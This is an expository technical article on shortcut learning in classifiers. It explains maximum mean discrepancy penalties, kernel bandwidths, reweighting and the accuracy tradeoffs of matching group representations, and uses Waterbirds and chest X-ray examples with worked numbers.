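# Penalising differences between groups' representations to stop shortcut learning: maximum mean discrepancy and its limits

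## Shortcuts, groups and the idea of matching representations

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model predicts from a feature that accompanied the right answer in its training data but need not accompany it elsewhere. If most cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a classifier can score well by detecting grass, but it will then miss a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding test conditions. In one of its examples, a classifier detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and it could predict pneumonia fairly well from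 the hospital alone because the disease is more common at some hospitals than at others.

Researchers have studied shortcut learning under many names. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, mention spurious correlations, confounders and Clever Hans behaviour (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner). In one of many remedies, the developer sorts the training examples into groups by the suspect feature and adds a penalty to the training objective that grows with the difference between the groups' distributions of internal representations in the model.

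### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds of either water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, so a model that takes the shortcut can classify 95% of them correctly from the background alone.

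The label, Y, is what the model should predict, here the type of bird. The spurious attribute, Z, is the recorded property on which the model should not rely, here the background. A group consists of all the examples that share one value of Z, which makes two groups, the land pictures and the water pictures. Sagawa and colleagues use the word for each combination of label and attribute, and by that count there are four. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on discovering such groups automatically, gives the number of images in each combination:

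| Training images / test images | Land background (Z = 0) | Water background (Z = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird (Y = 0) | 3,498 / 2,255 | 184 / 2,255 |
| Waterbird (Y = 1) | 56 / 642 | 1,057 / 642 |

A classifier that ignores the bird and labels an image "waterbird" whenever it detects water is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, an accuracy of 95%. On the test images it is right on 2,897 of 5,794, exactly half. In both sets it misclassifies every landbird on water and every waterbird on land. Its training accuracy is still 95% because those two groups together contain only 240 training images.

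The two sets differ in how often each kind of bird appears on each background. The birds themselves are alike, and landbirds make up about 77% of one set and 78% of the other. Any such change between a model's training data and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift. The kind that makes shortcuts fail is this one, in which the link between Y and Z changes and everything else stays the same.

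A test set with the same mix as the training set would never have exposed the rule. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, location and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all separated the two equally well, so nothing in the training images favoured shape. The network learned to use location, and it did no better than chance once stars and moons could appear anywhere.

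Real networks usually fall somewhere between the background rule and a sound one. Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ordinary empirical risk minimisation, which minimises the average loss over the training examples and includes no remedy for shortcuts. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and attribute it handled worst, was 60.0%. The average can hide this weakness because it weights each combination by its share of the training data, and waterbirds on land have a share of 1.2%. A model that got 40% of them wrong and made no other mistake would still average 99.5%. Training accuracy didn't reveal the problem either, since the network had fitted practically every training image in all four combinations.

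A test set with the same mix as the training set would have held about 64 waterbirds on land, too few to measure the problem reliably. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the test set only because they were making the pictures themselves. They could not produce more examples of the rare combinations for their other two datasets, one of celebrity faces and one of sentence pairs.

Researchers can only partly explain why ordinary training relies on the background when it could use the bird. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, describe shortcuts as features that are easy to represent, and note that models use them even when the foreground object would be enough for the best possible performance. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves, for one simple setting where the true pattern is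 the exclusive-or function, that the spurious feature competes with the real one during training and eventually suppresses it. However, the main theorem covers a spurious correlation of maximal strength, whereas the correlation in Waterbirds has 240 exceptions. More data would not obviously solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues observe that very large datasets still contain systematic biases, many of which reflect real regularities, such as cows mostly standing on grass.

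### The penalty

A neural network classifier has two parts. The first turns the input X, here a photograph, into a vector of numbers φ(X), its representation or embedding. The second, the final layer h, turns that vector into a prediction. The final layer never receives the photograph itself, so it can use the background only if φ(X) carries some trace of it. The remedy is to train the network on a sum of two terms:

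total loss = average of ℓ( h(φ(X)), Y ) + λ · D( distribution of φ(X) given Z = 0, distribution of φ(X) given Z = 1 )

The first term is the ordinary prediction loss, where ℓ measures how far a prediction is from the label. The second is the invariance penalty, where D is a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical, and λ sets how much that distance counts. D is usually maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) or its square, partly for convenience. MMD is the largest difference between the two groups' average values of any function in a certain class. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) remark in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that other techniques would also work in principle, including adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to recover Z from the representation while the first is trained to prevent this.

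If training brings D down to zero, the vectors from land pictures and water pictures follow the same distribution, and so does anything the final layer computes from them. The network must therefore predict "waterbird" at the same rate in both groups. The background rule violates this condition because it predicts "waterbird" for every water picture and no land picture. Without the background to rely on, the network can lower its prediction loss only by finding another feature, and the hope is that this will be the bird.

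In *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) trained new classifiers to predict the attribute from the representation, to test whether the groups had become indistinguishable. One dataset contains faces of 38 people lit from five directions, with the person as the label and the lighting as the attribute. A classifier could identify the lighting about 96% of the time from the raw images, and 44% or 57% of the time from the learned representation, depending on the classifier. Chance would be 20%, so the representation still contained a good deal of information about the lighting. Accuracy on the person rose from 78% to about 85%. These results can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because the model also had an independence assumption built in. Removing the attribute also doesn't guarantee better prediction of the label. On product reviews, Louizos and colleagues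 found that removing the product category did not necessarily improve the prediction of sentiment.

The weight λ needs tuning. Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2014) write in *Deep Domain Confusion* that the penalty has no effect on the representation if λ is too low, and that too high a value produces a degenerate representation in which all the points lie too close together. In the extreme case, the network could map every photograph to the same vector, which would make the groups match perfectly but leave the final layer with no information about the photographs.

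A more serious difficulty is that the penalty as written above would push the network away from a representation that recorded the bird perfectly and the background not at all. As the table shows, 98% of the land pictures in the training set show landbirds, but only 15% of the water pictures do, so even this representation would have very different distributions in the two groups. One repair is to reweight the training examples so that label and attribute are independent in the weighted data, and then compare the groups. Another is to compare land pictures with water pictures separately among landbirds and among waterbirds. This second approach is a conditional penalty, whereas a marginal penalty compares the whole groups and ignores the label.

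### What the method requires

Before training starts, someone has to suspect that the background is a shortcut and record it for the training examples. Makar and colleagues list this as a limitation of their approach, but note that such labels often already exist as metadata. They add that a developer who suspects a shortcut but doesn't know which one can use exploratory tools such as saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a prediction. Deciding what counts as a shortcut is still a judgement about the problem. Veitch and colleagues informally define a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter", and analysts with different purposes can reasonably disagree about what that is. For example, a film's genre may be a fair clue to how favourable a review is in one application and an unwanted one in another.

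The penalty applies only during training, so at test time the network can make a prediction from the photograph alone, without Z. This matters in practice because a user who uploads a picture of a bird will not usually label the background.

The training data must also contain exceptions. Makar and colleagues assume that every combination of label and attribute that could occur if the two were independent does occur in the training distribution. If the cells with 56 and 184 images had been empty, bird type and background would have been perfectly correlated in the training data, and no comparison between groups could have separated them. Fifty-six images technically satisfy the assumption, but they are few for estimating the distribution of a high-dimensional vector.

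Finally, Z has to divide the examples into discrete groups. If Z has two values, there is one comparison to make. If it has more, Makar and colleagues suggest comparing every pair of groups, while Louizos and colleagues compare each group with the whole dataset. For ten hospitals, the first method takes 45 comparisons and the second takes ten.

### Where the idea came from

MMD was used in statistical testing before it was used in training. *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2006) proposed a test based on it for whether two samples come from the same distribution, and *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) set out the theory at length. The intended uses included deciding whether measurements of gene activity from two laboratories can be analysed together and finding which fields in two databases correspond. Tzeng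 and colleagues trained a network to minimise the test statistic for domain adaptation, where a model has labelled examples from one source (such as Amazon product photographs) and must work on another (such as webcam pictures of the same kinds of office object) with few or no labels. Their objective was a classification loss plus λ times the squared MMD between source and target, which has the same form as the formula above with the domain as Z. Without labels from the webcam pictures, the network reached 59.4% accuracy on them, against 52.2% for the best earlier method in their comparison. Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, extended the penalty from one layer to the last three, reasoning that later layers are the most specific to the training data. They also combined several kernels, the functions that score how similar two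 points are.

Also in 2015, Louizos and colleagues applied the penalty to fairness. They wanted representations that could be used to predict, for example, a person's credit rating but not their gender, and they treated fairness and domain adaptation as a single problem of removing a known factor. They also singled out the harder case in which the factor correlates with the label, as it does in Waterbirds. Research on shortcuts took up the penalty from 2021, with Veitch and colleagues working on text and then Makar and colleagues on images. Its aim differed from that of domain adaptation, which prepares a model for one particular target using unlabelled examples from it. Makar and colleagues wanted a classifier whose error rate would stay the same however often waterbirds appeared on land, and they trained it without any pictures from the new setting.

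## Maximum mean discrepancy worked through on a small example

MMD measures how far apart two groups of embeddings are by a search over functions. Each function f in a chosen class F turns an embedding into a score, and the search looks for the largest difference between the groups' average scores. Gretton and colleagues write this as

MMD(p, q) = sup over f in F of ( average of f(x) for x from p − average of f(y) for y from q )

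Here p and q are the distributions of the embeddings in the two groups, and "sup" (supremum) means the largest value, or the limit the values approach if there is no largest one.

The usefulness of MMD depends on which functions F contains. If F contained every function, one of them would score 1 on each land picture in a batch and 0 on each water picture, however alike the groups were, because no two pictures have exactly the same embedding. But if F contained only very simple functions, all of them might miss a real difference. Gretton and colleagues therefore want a class rich enough that MMD is zero only for identical distributions, but restricted enough that an estimate from a sample quickly approaches the true value as the sample grows.

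### From a search to a sum over pairs

A kernel supplies such a class. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance between x and y, and σ is the bandwidth. The similarity is 1 for identical points, 0.61 at a distance of σ, 0.14 at 2σ and 0.01 at 3σ. With x fixed, k is a smooth bump centred on x. F consists of the functions that one can build by adding such bumps together with positive or negative weights, provided that the size of the result is at most 1. For bumps at z₁, z₂, … with weights c₁, c₂, …, the squared size is the sum of cᵢcⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs. A function that changes sharply over a distance much shorter than σ needs large weights of opposite sign, so it is too large to belong to F unless its values are tiny.

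In the space of these functions (a reproducing kernel Hilbert space), the value f(x) equals the inner product of f with the bump centred on x. The average of f over p is therefore the inner product of f with μ_p, the average of all the bumps centred on embeddings from p. The quantity to maximise becomes the inner product of f with μ_p − μ_q. Among functions of size 1, the best is the one that points in the same direction as μ_p − μ_q, and the maximum is the length of that difference. Squaring it and multiplying out gives

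MMD²(p, q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E is the average, x and x′ are independent draws from p, and y and y′ are independent draws from q. In words, MMD² is the average similarity within the first group, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. The search over functions has disappeared, and what remains is a sum over pairs of embeddings.

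Up to a constant, the winning function's value at a point t is the average similarity of t to the first group minus its average similarity to the second. Statisticians call it the witness function, because it is positive where the first group is denser and negative where the second is. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) uses it to pick out anomalous observations, and notes that if a small fraction ε of one group departs from the other, the witness function grows in proportion to ε but MMD² only in proportion to ε². So if one water picture in ten has an embedding that reveals the background, and the other nine are distributed just like land pictures, the penalty is a hundredth of what it would be if all ten did.

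### Four points by hand

Suppose a network turns each photograph into one number, its embedding. Two land photographs (group A) have the embeddings 0 and 1, and two water photographs (group B) have the embeddings 1 and 2. With σ = 1, the similarity between two embeddings is 1 at distance 0, 0.607 at distance 1 and 0.135 at distance 2.

Within A there are four ordered pairs if each point also counts as a pair with itself, and their average similarity is (1 + 0.607 + 0.607 + 1)/4 = 0.803. B has the same spacing and the same average. Between the groups, the average is (0.607 + 0.135 + 1 + 0.607)/4 = 0.587. So

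MMD² = 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.587 = 0.432

The original definition gives the same answer. Before scaling, the witness function is 0.432 at 0, zero at 1 and −0.432 at 2. It averages 0.216 over A and −0.216 over B, a difference of 0.432. The function's size is √0.432 = 0.658. Dividing the function by this gives it size 1 and makes the difference 0.658, which is the MMD.

Pairing a point with itself always gives a similarity of 1, and this inflates the averages within the groups. Leaving out the self-pairs, the average within each group is just 0.607 and the result is

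0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.587 = 0.039

The between-group pair with both points at 1 stays in because it consists of two different pictures. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016), a review of the field, calls estimates that include self-pairs V-statistics and those that leave them out U-statistics. Only the U-statistic is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many samples.

The two estimates from the same four numbers differ by a factor of eleven, and the unbiased one is not the better of the two here. Suppose that each land picture has embedding 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each water picture 1 or 2. The true MMD² is then 0.432. A batch with two pictures of each kind has sixteen equally likely outcomes. The unbiased estimate is below 0.04 in nine of them and above 0.78 in the other seven, with a maximum of 1.73. These values average 0.432, but none of them is close to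 it. The estimate with self-pairs averages 0.629. The unbiased estimate can also be negative. In a batch where both groups have the embeddings 0 and 1, it is −0.393, while the estimate with self-pairs is zero.

### Matching means and matching whole distributions

Now let group A have the embeddings −1 and 1, and group B −2 and 2. Both means are zero, so a penalty on the difference between means would also be zero. Yet any later layer that can compute an absolute value could separate the groups perfectly with a threshold of 1.5. With the Gaussian kernel at σ = 1 and self-pairs included, MMD² is 0.568 + 0.500 − 2 × 0.309 = 0.45.

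The penalty on means is itself a form of MMD, with the product xy as its kernel (the linear kernel). Other kernels can miss differences in higher moments. Gretton and colleagues mention the polynomial kernel of degree two, which cannot distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in kurtosis, a measure of how heavy their tails are. They plot the witness function for such a pair, a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution, using a Gaussian kernel. The function is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace distribution is denser, and positive in between.

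A kernel is called characteristic if MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, and the proof is short for embeddings in a closed, bounded region. Two distributions are identical if every bounded continuous function has the same average under both. Sums of Gaussian bumps can approximate any continuous function on such a region to within any error ε. If MMD is zero, every such sum has the same average under both distributions, so the averages of the continuous function can differ by at most 2ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the averages are equal. Equivalently, according to *Learning Compact Features via In-Training Representation Alignment* (2022), minimising MMD with a Gaussian kernel amounts to matching moments of every order, while a linear kernel matches only the first.

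Papers that report results for "MMD" do not always use a characteristic kernel. *Estimating individual treatment effect* (2016) matches the representations of treated and untreated patients to predict how treatment would affect each one, and its MMD results use the linear version. On a partly simulated dataset about home visits to infants, this version still reduced the error in the estimated individual effects to 0.73, from 0.88 without a penalty. On a second dataset, about employment, it made almost no difference.

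### One training step

The same paper sets out the training procedure. For each small batch of examples, the program computes the embeddings and predictions, and splits the embeddings into groups by attribute. It then computes the gradients of the penalty and the prediction loss. It updates the final layer h using only the gradient of the prediction loss, since the penalty does not depend on h. It updates the earlier layers, which compute φ(X), using the gradient of the prediction loss plus λ times the gradient of the penalty.

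What the penalty does to a single embedding b in group B is visible from its gradient. With n examples in group B, the estimate with self-pairs has the derivative

(2 / nσ²) × ( average over a in A of k(a, b)(b − a) − average over b′ in B of k(b′, b)(b − b′) )

Training moves against the gradient, so the first average pulls b towards the points of group A, and the second pushes it away from the other points of its own group. Rustamov (2019), in *Closed-form Expressions for Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Applications to Wasserstein Auto-Encoders*, describes the same two forces in the related problem of giving embeddings a normal distribution.

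In the example with A = {0, 1} and B = {1, 2}, A pulls the point at 2 with a force of 0.439 and B's other point, at 1, pushes it away with a force of 0.303, so it moves towards A at a rate of 0.135. For each of the two points at 1, the pull and the push act in the same direction, so the one in A moves up and the one in B moves down, both at a rate of 0.607. If the points could move freely, one step of size 1 would put A at about 0.14 and 1.61 and B at about 0.39 and 1.86, and MMD² would drop from 0.432 to 0.020. The points can't move freely in a real network, because all the pictures share the same weights and the prediction loss also acts on those weights.

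With only two points in each group, even the direction in which a point moves depends on the estimator. Leaving out self-pairs doubles the push between neighbours to 0.607, so the point at 2 moves away from A. With 50 points per group, leaving them out changes the push by only 2%.

Most implementations minimise MMD² rather than MMD. *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine* (2026) explains that the square root is numerically unstable near zero, where training is meant to end up. The unbiased estimate of MMD² can also be negative, in which case it has no real square root. The same paper raises the penalty's weight gradually, on the grounds that strong matching at the start can suppress real differences between patients before the network has learned anything useful from them.

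### Choosing the bandwidth

The bandwidth decides which differences the penalty can detect. For A = {0, 1} and B = {1, 2}, three choices give:

| Bandwidth σ | MMD² with self-pairs | Unbiased MMD² | Largest gradient on any point (with self-pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.500 | −0.500 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1 | 0.432 | 0.039 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.010 |

At σ = 0.1, two points a distance of 1 apart have a similarity of practically zero. The penalty with self-pairs is at its highest, but moving any point slightly leaves it practically unchanged, so training has practically no gradient to learn from. Rustamov explains that the exponentials are factors in the gradient, so learning becomes difficult or impossible when they are vanishingly small.

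At σ = 10, all the similarities are close to 1, and MMD² is roughly the squared difference between the means divided by σ², here 1/100. The Gaussian kernel is still characteristic, but in practice MMD² now measures little more than the difference in means. For {−1, 1} and {−2, 2}, which differ only in spread, MMD² falls from 0.45 at σ = 1 to 0.0006 at σ = 10.

Gretton and colleagues set σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sample, a heuristic they use as a compromise between these extremes. The pooled sample 0, 1, 1, 2 has six pairs, with distances 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, so σ = 1. The median changes as the embeddings move during training. Recomputing σ for each batch keeps it close to the typical distance between embeddings, but Rustamov notes that the strength of the penalty then varies from batch to batch.

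A single bandwidth may also not be enough. Deka and Sutherland (2022), in *MMD-B-Fair*, warn that a network can learn to hide the attribute at a scale very different from the kernel's. Suppose landbirds have the embedding −1 and waterbirds 1 on land backgrounds, and −0.95 and 1.05 on water backgrounds, with both birds equally common on each. At σ = 1, MMD² is only 0.0007, although the background can always be read from the embedding's second decimal place. At σ = 0.05, MMD² is 0.39. Deka and Sutherland use a grid of Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths, and Müller and Berens, who compare two parts of the embedding rather than two groups, mix bandwidths from 1/8 to 8.

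When several bandwidths are mixed, one can dominate the sum. Rustamov derives a formula for how much the unbiased estimate fluctuates when the embeddings already have the desired normal distribution. For eight-dimensional embeddings and σ² = 8, the formula gives a standard deviation more than 300 times as large as for a bandwidth one tenth the size. Rustamov therefore divides each estimate by its standard deviation before adding them up.

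Many developers try several values. Makar and colleagues chose among bandwidths of 10, 100 and 1,000 and penalty weights λ of 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million. They used a two-step validation procedure because the penalty can overfit the training data. Such large weights can make sense because a wide kernel makes MMD² tiny, as the bottom row of the table shows, so λ is hard to interpret without knowing the bandwidth.

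### What a batch can measure

The number of pairs in the sum grows with the square of the number of examples. All 4,795 training images in Waterbirds would make about 11.5 million distinct pairs, but a batch of 64, the size that Deka and Sutherland used, makes only 2,016. Gretton and colleagues also give a version whose computation grows in proportion to the number of examples, but it needs more data to be as reliable. Since training works in batches anyway, noise is usually a bigger problem than the amount of computation.

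A batch of 64 from Waterbirds contains on average 47 land pictures and 17 water pictures. These are too few to estimate the density of embeddings with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but MMD does not require a density estimate. Gretton and colleagues tested it on pairs of Gaussian distributions in up to 2,500 dimensions, with 250 samples from each. When the distributions had different means, the best of their MMD tests outperformed all the other methods in high dimensions. That result may not carry over to Waterbirds batches, because real embeddings are less tidy than Gaussians and 17 samples are far fewer than 250.

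A conditional penalty compares the groups separately for each label, so each comparison uses far fewer examples. On average, the same batch contains 0.7 waterbirds on land, and nearly half of such batches would contain none, leaving nothing to compare. Makar and colleagues make a similar calculation for a batch of 16 in which one example in ten has the positive label. One of the two comparisons then uses only about two examples, which is as bad as the four-point example or worse.

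Small batches also bias the estimate if it includes self-pairs. When two groups of m and n examples come from the same distribution, the true MMD² is zero, but the estimate averages (1/m + 1/n) × (1 − s), where s is the average similarity of two different examples. For 47 and 17 examples and s = 0.6, that is 0.032. The bias is harmful mainly because it depends on s. Drawing all the embeddings closer together raises s and lowers the penalty, even though the groups already match. The unbiased estimate averages zero for any s, so once the groups match, drawing the embeddings together does not lower the penalty on average.

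### Shrinking the embeddings

When the groups differ, shrinking the embeddings lowers the penalty under either estimator. The Gaussian kernel depends only on the ratio d/σ, so dividing every embedding by ten has the same effect as multiplying the bandwidth by ten. In the four-point example, this reduces MMD² with self-pairs from 0.432 to 0.010, a factor of more than forty. The smaller embeddings still contain all the information that distinguished the groups, and multiplying the final layer's weights by ten gives exactly the same predictions as before.

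*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) discusses the extreme case for a different distance, where the embedding collapses to a single point. It describes an extra term that penalises any dimension of the embedding whose standard deviation falls below 1. The term was mostly unnecessary in its experiments because the network also had to reconstruct its input from the embedding, which would have been impossible after a collapse. A classifier's prediction loss also works against complete collapse, but it does much less to prevent shrinking, because the final layer can undo it.

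If the penalty is too strong, the prediction loss may not prevent collapse either. When Deka and Sutherland minimised a normalised MMD directly on census data, with income as the label and gender as the attribute, the groups matched perfectly but income predictions were no better than chance. Their own method instead minimises the probability that a statistical test based on MMD would detect a difference, which cannot exceed 1. *Rethink Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (2020) analyses a milder problem, in which minimising MMD makes the classes harder to separate using the features.

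The usual remedy for shrinking is to fix the scale. *Estimating individual treatment effect* either projects each representation to length 1 or uses batch normalisation with a fixed scale, which shifts and rescales the embeddings in every batch. Rustamov gives each dimension a mean of zero and a variance of one before computing the penalty, which also allows the same bandwidth to be used throughout training. In the four-point example, this turns {0, 1} and {1, 2} into {−1.41, 0} and {0, 1.41}, with an MMD² of 0.49. The shrunken version, {0, 0.1} and {0.1, 0.2}, becomes exactly the same four numbers, so shrinking no longer lowers the penalty. Normalisation does not help with the birds at −1, −0.95, 1 and 1.05, because their overall spread is already about 1, and detecting the difference there requires a narrower kernel.

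According to *Representation Subspace Distance for Domain Adaptation Regression*, aligning the distributions of deep representations changes their scale, which classification tolerates but regression (predicting a quantity instead of a class) does not. The survey *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) lists this among the disadvantages of minimising MMD.

### Penalising the embedding or the output

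The same formula works on the network's final predictions. If the groups' embeddings match, their outputs must match too, but matching outputs don't guarantee matching embeddings. Suppose the layers after the embedding t compute |t − 1|. Group A, with embeddings 0 and 1, then has outputs 1 and 0, and group B, with embeddings 1 and 2, has outputs 0 and 1. The two groups' outputs match perfectly, but their embeddings are still 0.432 apart.

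Penalising the output has practical advantages. For a two-class problem, the output is one number, and its distribution is much easier to estimate from 17 examples than that of a long vector. The output is also harder to shrink, because moving all the predicted probabilities closer together would raise the prediction loss. The penalty also lets the network keep information about the background that does not affect the prediction. With hard yes-or-no predictions, MMD² is a constant times the squared difference between the two groups' rates of "yes" predictions.

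Matching embeddings is useful when the embeddings will be reused, because a new final layer trained without a penalty can pick up any trace of the attribute that the old one ignored. Deka and Sutherland therefore aim for a representation that no kernel, not just one particular kernel, can use to tell the groups apart. They trained representations on insurance records to predict patients' risk of death while hiding their age, then trained ordinary classifiers on those representations to predict five other medical conditions. They scored the classifiers on a scale where 100 means that, among patients with the same true label, every age group gets each prediction equally often. Classifiers built on the conditional version of their method scored between 87 and 98, compared with 55 to 61 for an adversarial method. On every condition, the conditional version's accuracy was within four percentage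 points of the most accurate method's. The experiment did not test a penalty on outputs, but such a penalty would have constrained only the original risk prediction, not what new classifiers could extract from the embedding.

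## Birds and chest X-rays: the penalty combined with reweighting

Makar and colleagues use a marginal penalty and reweight the examples to correct for the different shares of waterbirds on land and water. They apply the weights to both the prediction loss and the penalty. Their argument for doing so depends on assumptions about how the label and the attribute produce the picture.

### The causal assumptions

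The assumptions are that the label Y and the attribute Z both affect the input X, but neither affects the other. Changing the background of a photograph does not change the species of the bird. Y and Z are correlated only because of some third factor, such as where the data was collected. Y also affects X only through one aspect of X, called X*, which in a bird picture is the bird's appearance. Some function would recover X* exactly from X, though the developer need not know that function. Waterbirds more or less satisfies these assumptions because its makers pasted the birds onto the backgrounds.

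Real data may not satisfy these assumptions. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, consider them plausible for chest X-rays with pneumonia as the label and the patient's sex as the attribute, because pneumonia causes the abnormal findings in the image and its appearance depends little on the patient's sex. Their counterexample is an electrocardiogram with a heart condition as the label and age as the attribute. The same condition looks very different in a child and in an adult, so the theory would have to describe the best predictor differently.

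Given the assumptions, one can calculate how much an ideal classifier would rely on the background after ordinary training on unlimited data. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, derive the formula:

log-odds of Y = 1 given X = log-odds of Y = 1 given X* + log( P(z | Y = 1) / P(z | Y = 0) )

Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and 90% of each appear on their usual background. A water background then multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by nine, and a land background divides them by nine. If the bird's appearance alone makes it 80% likely to be a waterbird (odds of 4 to 1), the classifier raises that probability to 97% on water and lowers it to 31% on land. Both probabilities are correct for the training data, where a bird that looks like this on land usually is a landbird. If the bird's appearance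 leaves no doubt, a factor of nine hardly changes the probability. This calculation therefore can't explain why real networks misclassify clear pictures of gulls. Those errors have more to do with the background being easier to learn.

### The idealised population

Makar and colleagues aim for a risk-invariant classifier, meaning one whose average loss, or risk, is the same in every population of a certain family. The family contains all populations that have the same share of each label and in which the picture depends on bird and background in the same way, whatever the link between Y and Z.

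The family includes the idealised population, in which Y and Z are independent. In that population the background gives no information about the bird, so the best predictor uses only X*. The relation between X* and Y is the same in every population of the family, so a predictor that uses only X* has the same risk in all of them. The best predictor for the idealised population is therefore also the best risk-invariant one. In the example above, this predictor gives the doubtful bird an 80% chance of being a waterbird on either background.

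Matton and colleagues, working on language models, reach the same predictor without retraining. A second model rewrites each text with every possible value of the attribute, for instance by changing the names and pronouns in a biography used to predict occupation. The original model's predictions are then averaged over these versions. The correct weight for each version is the probability of that attribute value given X* in the training data. For the doubtful bird, the weights are 0.74 for water and 0.26 for land, so the averaged prediction is 0.74 × 97% + 0.26 × 31% = 80%. Equal weights would give 64%, which is the wrong probability, but Matton and colleagues prove that equal weights still rank examples in the right order.

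### The weights

Makar and colleagues instead change the training. They give an example with label y and attribute z the weight

u(y, z) = P(y) P(z) / P(y, z)

which is how common the combination would be under independence, divided by how common it is. In the balanced example, each common combination makes up 45% of the data and would make up 25% under independence, so its weight is 0.25/0.45 = 0.56. Each rare combination makes up 5% and has a weight of 5.

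Unequal weights make averages noisier. A standard measure of the loss is the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. Here it is 1/(0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5²) = 36% of the actual number. The same calculation for two other training sets gives:

| Training data | Y = 1, usual attribute | Y = 0, usual attribute | Y = 1, unusual attribute | Y = 0, unusual attribute | Effective sample |
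|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced classes, 90% correlation | 0.56 | 0.56 | 5 | 5 | 36% |
| Waterbirds, original training set | 0.27 | 0.78 | 14.7 | 5.2 | 25% |
| X-rays: 30% have pneumonia (90% of women, 10% of men) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 3 | 7 | 43% |

In the original Waterbirds set, each of the 56 waterbirds on land counts 54 times as much as a waterbird on water, and the 56 together account for 17% of the total weight. Makar and D'Amour warn that very skewed rates make the penalty volatile. In a batch of 64, for example, a single waterbird on land would make up about 29% of the land group's weight.

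*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) introduced a method with a similar structure, called *Nuisance-Randomized Distillation*. The method weights examples by P(y)/P(y | z), which is u written another way. It then searches a restricted set of representations for the one with the most information about the label in the weighted population.

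### What the unweighted penalty costs

Suppose that 90% of the water pictures and 10% of the land pictures show waterbirds. If the two groups' representations match exactly, any classifier that uses them predicts "waterbird" at the same rate r in both groups. Its error rate is then at least |0.9 − r| on the water pictures and at least |r − 0.1| on the land pictures. These add up to at least 0.8, so with groups of equal size the average error is at least 40%. Classifying the training pictures by background alone would give an error of only 10%.

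Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved the general result in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. If a classifier gives positive predictions at the same rate in two groups (demographic parity), its error rates in the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates (their shares of positive examples). If the prediction rates differ, this minimum falls by the difference between them. For the two error rates to add up to only 0.2 in the bird example, the classifier would have to predict "waterbird" at least 60 percentage points more often on water than on land.

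A classifier that ignores the background can't get its error down to 40%. Suppose it predicts "waterbird" for a fraction a of waterbirds and a fraction b of landbirds. Equal prediction rates on the two backgrounds require 0.9a + 0.1b = 0.1a + 0.9b, so a = b. Its predictions then don't depend on the type of bird, and it is wrong half the time. To reach 40%, a classifier has to predict "waterbird" more often on land than on water for the same type of bird. One way is to predict it for every waterbird and four ninths of the landbirds on land, but for only five ninths of the waterbirds and none of the landbirds on water.

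Makar and D'Amour saw this reversal in practice. They trained a network to detect pneumonia on a set of X-rays where most of the women had pneumonia and most of the men did not. The unweighted marginal penalty made the network's predictions depend on sex in the opposite direction to the correlation in the data.

Matching the groups raises the error less when their base rates are closer. Zhao and Gordon used census data in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had a high income, and matched the groups by adversarial training instead of MMD. Without matching, the rates of positive predictions differed by 0.189 and the overall error was 15.7%. A moderate penalty reduced the difference to 0.032 and raised the error to 16.6%. A penalty ten times as strong reduced the difference only to 0.028 and raised the error to 20.1%.

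Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a related bound for models that must work in two domains:

error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ ½ ( d(labels) − d(representations) )²

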